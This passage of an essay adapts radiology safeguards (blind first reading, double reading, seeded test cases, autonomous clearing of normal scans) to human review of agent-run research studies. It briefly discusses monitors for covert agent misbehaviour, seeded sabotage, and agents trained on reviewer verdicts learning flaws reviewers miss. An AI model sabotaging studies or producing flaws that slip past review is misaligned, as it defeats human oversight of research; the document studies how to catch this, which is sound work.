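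For now, giving signers some of the protections of a licence would be easier to justify than also requiring an exam. A law could forbid a company to dismiss or demote someone for refusing to approve a study, and require it to keep the trace and the signer's written reasons. Neither rule depends on knowing in advance who is good at the job, and the records would make it easier to find out.

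## Applying radiology's safeguards to agent-run research

The law can give signers reasons to check carefully, but it does little to help them find errors. Radiology has procedures that help. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the software's marks, or two radiologists can read it separately. A hospital can mix in cases with known answers to see how many errors its readers catch. Software can take over the easiest scans, which leaves people more time for the rest. A lab could copy all of these procedures, but most of them take far more work for a study than for a scan.

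### Reading before seeing the machine's answer

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reader has given their own. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study that did this. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the software's output. If they decided not to call a woman back but the software had recommended it, two or three senior readers looked at the mammogram again, this time with the software's marks.

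In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers caught far more of the cancers the software had missed when they read without its help. However, reading alone first helps only if the radiologist sticks to that reading after seeing that the software marked nothing. The experiment didn't test whether radiologists do so, because the two readings were six weeks apart.

Jarmak cites more direct evidence from outside radiology, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people. It tested steps that interrupt quick acceptance of a machine's answer, a category that includes asking people for their own answer first. These steps reduced overreliance on the machine but did not eliminate it. Explanations of the machine's answers did not reduce it. The most effective steps mainly helped people who tend to enjoy effortful thinking and were also the least popular, so a lab that chose its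 review procedure based on signers' preferences would probably reject the most effective one.

A research signer can't read the result before the agent does, because the agent has to run the study to produce it. But before the run, the lab could ask the signer to write down which comparison would settle the question, how large an effect would count, and which mistake would most easily produce a false success. After the run, the signer would see the raw scores and write a conclusion before opening the agent's report. The lab would need software that withholds the report until then and stores the signer's dated answers.

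For example, an equal-budget comparison overturned one agent's claim in the shadow evaluations. A signer who had asked for that comparison in advance would notice if the report left it out, while one who started from the report would have to realize without prompting that it was missing.

This procedure works best when a person chose the question. If the agent chose it, the signer can't write anything down until the agent makes a proposal, which may then influence what they write. The raw scores also come only from experiments the agent decided to run. To reach a fully independent answer, as a radiologist does in half a minute, the signer would have to redo the research.

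Filling in the form could also become routine, and after fifty studies a signer may write the same three sentences each time. The signer would then get the kind of credit that mock jurors gave for a first reading, without catching any more errors. Jarmak recommends questions that can't be answered by ticking a box. For research, one might ask which result in the study would have come out differently if the claim were false. Deadlines matter too. Jarmak cites a 2024 pathology study in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe, though no more frequent.

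### A second reader

European guidelines recommend double reading for screening mammograms, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how the Australian state of Victoria applies the usual rule. If two radiologists agree, their verdict is final, and if they disagree, a third looks at the image.

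The second reading of a mammogram takes little time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds, and finds that giving half of Norway's screen readings to software would have only a low to moderate impact on the total workload of radiologists at the country's breast centres.

Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader catches what the first one missed. Chen and Howe cite laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite that result and a later one in which using two searchers reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. The benefit of a second reader depends on how often both people miss the same things.

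Suppose a lab has 100 agent-run studies, 30 of them flawed, and one reader catches 60% of the flawed studies but wrongly delays approval of 5% of the sound ones. On average, that reader catches 18 flawed studies, misses 12, and wrongly delays 3.5 sound ones.

Suppose there is a second reader of the same ability who makes independent mistakes, and either reader can hold a study. The second reader would catch 60% of the 12 flawed studies that the first one missed, so about 5 would be approved. Together, the readers would wrongly hold about 7 sound studies. The flawed share of approved studies would drop from about 15% to 7%.

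The rule for settling disagreements makes a large difference. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to use software as a reader, finds that most designs send disagreements to another specialist, while a few call the woman back if either reader is suspicious. The table applies both rules to the invented studies.

| Arrangement | Flawed studies missed, of 30 | Sound studies wrongly held, of 70 |
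|---|---|---|
| One reader | 12 | 3.5 |
| Two independent readers, either can hold | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Two independent readers, an equally good third settles disagreements | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Two readers who make all the same mistakes | 12 | 3.5 |

A third reader who is no better than the others mainly reduces false alarms. That suits a screening programme, where a false alarm frightens a healthy woman. A lab should usually let either reader hold a study, because a wrongly held study leads to some extra checking, while a missed flaw can spread into later work. The third row also somewhat understates how well a third reader would do in research, because a reader who objects can often say where to look. If one reader says that test data leaked into training, the third can open the code and check.

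The last row describes two readers who rely on the same AI summary and miss the same flaws, so the second adds nothing. A less extreme case is more likely and harder to notice. Suppose the summary leaves out 10 of the 30 flaws, so neither reader can catch them, and each reader catches 90% of the other 20. Each still catches 18 of the 30, or 60%, as before, but together they now miss 10.2 flaws instead of 4.8. To detect this, the lab has to give both readers the same studies and count the flaws they both miss, because measuring one reader at a time won't reveal it.

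To keep the two readers independent, a lab could have one start from the code and trace and the other from the report. It could also give them different AI tools and record both verdicts before they talk. If the lab also trains its agents on reviewers' verdicts, it should leave one reader's verdicts out of the training. Otherwise, training will select for flaws that both readers miss.

The time needed for a second review is much harder to reduce. A second reading of 100 mammograms takes between 50 and 100 minutes. If a proper review of a study takes two working days, a second review of 100 studies takes 200 working days.

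The Swedish trial suggests a compromise, since its AI arm kept the second radiologist only for high-risk mammograms. A lab could keep second readers for results that will be used to train a new model or to support a claim that a model is safe. People can usually judge those consequences better than a program can identify flawed studies.

### Seeded cases as practice

A seeded case has a known answer and is mixed into ordinary work without warning. Evans and colleagues added 100 old mammograms to an American hospital's screening in this way. Airports in many countries use seeded cases all the time. Becker and colleagues describe how the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real traveller's bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. They also report that screeners in the United States have to retrain if their monthly score drops too low.

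Seeded cases can measure how many targets a person catches, and they might also keep that person alert when real targets are rare. Some laboratory evidence supports the effect on alertness, but that effect depends on what the seeded cases replace.

Chen and Howe proposed replacing the second radiologist with "catch trials", extra images that always contain a target and are followed by feedback. One person looks at each scan, and the time saved goes to the catch trials. They compared this procedure with double screening in two experiments, each with 34 young adults who were not radiologists. In each experiment, 14 people did the first readings, nearly all of them under both procedures, and the other 20 acted as reviewers.

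In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint letter T in a noisy image and ignored a similar-looking L. A T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and adding catch trials raised the share of all images with a target to 44%. The odds were about 9 to 1 that participants found more of the ordinary targets with catch trials than with double screening, but about 6 to 1 that they also raised more false alarms. The odds were only about 3 to 1 that they had become better at telling targets from background, as opposed to more willing to report one.

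The second experiment used more realistic images, with fuzzy discs for malignant tumours and sharp-edged discs for benign ones. Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a large clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

The catch trials were still of some use, because at the same workload one first reader with them did about as well as two without them. Equal workload is also the right basis for comparison in a lab, since a seeded study takes as long to review as a real one. On this evidence, a lab choosing between a second reader and a large number of seeded studies has no clear reason to expect more from the seeded studies.

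The first experiment by Becker and colleagues added seeded cases to the ordinary work instead of replacing part of it. The 102 students looked for a T among twelve similar shapes. They did 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra trials that gave feedback. Some students got the extra trials as a block halfway through, with a T in half of them. The others got them scattered throughout, with a T in every one.

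Both versions helped students find more of the ordinary targets, and neither was clearly better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. With the extra trials, students searched slightly longer before answering that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76 without them. A later experiment in the series suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

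If so, seeding flawed studies would do little to make a lab's signers more alert while real flaws are common, since they already expect to find them. Seeding should help alertness more as agents improve and flaws become rarer, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear (the low-prevalence effect). It could also help signers catch rare problems such as sabotage, but the experiments with a second letter suggest that the seeded sabotage would have to resemble real sabotage.

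### Seeded cases as a measurement

For now, the better reason to seed studies is to measure how many flawed studies signers catch, which most labs don't know. Suppose a lab seeds 20 flawed studies and a signer catches 12. The best estimate of the signer's sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide for the lab to judge well whether its review works. If 30 of the next 100 real studies are flawed, a signer at the bottom of that range would approve about 19 of them, and one at the top would approve about 6.

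The lab needs roughly 92 seeded flaws to narrow the range to about 10 percentage points on either side. At two working days per review, that would take one signer 184 working days. A radiologist could read 92 mammograms in an hour or two. The lab could pool results from several signers, but it would learn only how good they are on average and couldn't tell which of them to trust.

If real flaws are rare, a lab has to seed flaws instead of waiting for real ones to measure the catch rate. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 results are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of these, so a single miss would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

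Making a convincing seeded study also takes work, because someone has to start from a study that has passed careful checks, plant one flaw, and rerun the code so that the logs and figures match the altered version. The lab must withdraw the study as soon as the signer has decided, before anyone builds on it. It also needs to seed some sound studies, because otherwise a signer could catch every flaw by holding every study. Signers should know that the lab seeds studies, though not which ones. Chen and Howe similarly told their participants about the catch trials, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

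The most serious limitation is that a score applies only to the kinds of flaw the lab seeded. A signer who catches 12 of 20 data leaks may catch nearly all unfair comparisons and no sabotage. A lab should therefore also seed some deliberately corrupted studies, like those Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors. Flaws that people plant may also differ from those agents produce, and the set of planted flaws goes out of date as agents change. For conceptual research, a lab can plant a false step in an argument, as Carlsmith suggests, but it cannot start from an argument known to be right.

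### Scans that no radiologist reads

If careful review takes a lot of work, a lab might reserve it for the studies that need it. Radiology has begun to do this with scans. Most radiology AI products still require a person to look at every image, but two are certified in Europe to report clearly normal scans on their own. Both have a CE mark in Class IIb, which means they comply with European Union law for a fairly high-risk class of medical device.

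Oxipit (2022) announced the first of these certificates in March 2022. Its ChestLink software reports chest X-rays on which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. The company estimates on its product page that this could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before it was certified. A hospital that adopts it goes through three stages. The software first analyzes old X-rays to determine what share it could safely handle there. It then writes reports that company staff and the hospital's radiologists check. In the third stage, it reports alone.

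The company reports a sensitivity of 99% and "zero clinically relevant errors" during the pilot. Both can be true only if some misses don't count as clinically relevant. If 100,000 of the X-rays had shown something abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity would have passed 1,000 of them as normal.

Vara, a company in Berlin, received the first such certificate for mammograms in September 2026. Vara (2026) says the software can report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads all the rest. According to Constantin's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), the certificate covers only organized screening, not patients with symptoms.

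Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, attributes the certificate less to the model's accuracy than to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company has tracked every case since its first clinical use in 2019. ATMON monitors changes in a site's mammography machines, daily results, and cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. Muff does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system immediately, since national guidelines would first have to allow it.

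The evidence for leaving scans unread by a radiologist is weaker than the evidence for AI assistance. Vara's main study followed 461,818 German women. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reports that 6.7 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and that slightly fewer women were called back when AI was used. But Constantin points out that the study tested a different use of the software, in which radiologists were still responsible for every reading.

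In a Spanish trial, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract on cancer.fr reports that this approach found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual one, but also led to 14.8% more recalls, which exceeded the investigators' margin. The extra cancers came from scans that people read. Any cancers in the unread scans would mostly appear later as interval cancers, so the detection rate alone can't show that skipping those scans was safe.

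*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* combines several studies and finds that software caught 97.8% of abnormal scans on average while removing about 42% of all scans from radiologists' workload. Radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

### What radiologists' societies object to

In 2020, the leaders of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to wait before creating an approval route for autonomous radiology software. In a letter summarized in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that algorithms often do poorly on unfamiliar patients and equipment, and that nobody had a way to ensure the algorithms kept working over time. They also pointed out that a radiologist considers the patient's circumstances and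 notices findings nobody asked about. According to RAPS (2020), the two leaders thought safe autonomous reading was "a long way off".

Vara's monitoring partly addresses the argument about performance over time. It can quickly detect a new machine or a sudden jump in the number of scans the software clears, but not a cancer in a scan that nobody read, because the ground truth for that scan arrives months or years later.

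Britain's Royal College of Radiologists describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" in *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), though it expects this might change. It wants evidence requirements that increase with the software's autonomy, a national system for monitoring software in use, and a new review whenever a company significantly changes its model. The Australian and New Zealand college has asked its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

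Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, are more favourable and think the software could shorten British reporting delays, but they see several obstacles. British law requires a person to sign each report. There is no agreed definition of a normal X-ray, since one that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with lung disease may be worrying for a young patient. And a patient with a normal X-ray may still need a CT scan, for example a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight.

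They also describe two side effects that would affect a research lab. Once radiologists stop reading the normal scans, a hospital can no longer find the software's errors in the usual way, by comparing the software's reports with the radiologists'. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of these scans. Radiologists who see only difficult cases may also lose their sense of what normal looks like. Jarmak raises the same concern about engineers who see only the rare failures of an automated system.

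Re-reading a random sample is much less practical in research than in radiology. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, assuming the re-reader would notice any error. A radiologist can re-read 300 mammograms in 2.5 to 5 hours, but re-checking 300 research studies at two working days each would take 600 working days.

### Which research results could go unread

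The certificates depended on several conditions that most agent-run research doesn't meet.

| Condition | Screening scans | Agent-run studies |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow, fixed question | Whether the scan is clearly normal | Different for almost every study |
| Few bad cases | About 97% of mammograms are normal | Perhaps 30% of open-ended studies are flawed |
| A long supervised record | Over 500,000 X-rays for ChestLink, seven years for Vara | Agents change every few months |
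| Later ground truth | Biopsies and interval cancers | Often none |

The second condition has an especially large effect. Suppose a program screens the 100 invented studies first and a person reads only those it flags. If the program has 74% sensitivity and specificity, about what Luo and colleagues measured for a model that had the logs and code, it clears nearly 60 studies, about 8 of them flawed. The signer, who still catches 60%, misses about 9 of the 22 flawed studies that remain. In total, nearly 17 flawed studies get through, compared with 12 when the signer read everything.

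However, the signer now has only about 40 studies to read and can spend two and a half times as long on each. If the extra time raises their sensitivity to 80%, about 12 flawed studies get through, the same as before. So with a program of this quality, selective review helps only if the signer uses the extra time well enough to exceed 80%.

Computer-checked proofs are a clear exception. The checker applies the same narrow, exact test to every proof, so it is just as reliable when many attempts are wrong or come from a new model. Once a person has confirmed the formal statement and the assumptions, there is a stronger case for leaving the proof unread than for leaving a mammogram unread.

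Faster algorithms are also candidates for the same treatment when a program can verify their correctness exactly, as with AlphaTensor. For experiments, a lab would have to approve individual claims instead of whole studies. The claim "this code produces this figure" needs only a successful rerun. "This method raises the score on these benchmarks by 10 points" might need several runs with new seeds, on test data that neither the agent nor the people selecting methods had used. A program could approve both claims if a person had checked the test procedure. "This method makes models less deceptive" would still need a human signer, because it depends on whether the benchmarks measure deception.

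This division would remove some routine work, but the lab would have to mark the unchecked claims clearly. Otherwise, the checked claims would make them seem more credible.

A lab could also use risk to decide which cases people review, without letting a program approve anything. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment on catching covert misbehaviour by agents, in which sending selected cases to people raised the catch rate by about 15% compared with spreading the same attention over every case. The monitors raised false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. That rate is manageable for 100 actions, but a million would produce 10,000 false alarms. Jarmak also recommends that people review some unflagged cases, because the lab would otherwise never learn what the monitors miss.

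For anything less certain than a proof, a lab could follow ChestLink's stages. The program would first judge old studies whose errors have since come to light, then work alongside signers, and approve results alone only if its record was good. But that record would apply only to a particular combination of agent, program and type of study. Under the Royal College's demand for a review after each significant change, a lab would have to restart the supervised stage every few months, perhaps before completing it.

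The lab would also need a fallback like Vara's for when results start to look wrong. A screening site can return to full reading only if it still employs enough radiologists, and a lab that had cut back on signers would have the same problem. But a lab can stop approving studies until people have caught up, an option that hospitals often lack because a patient may not be able to wait.
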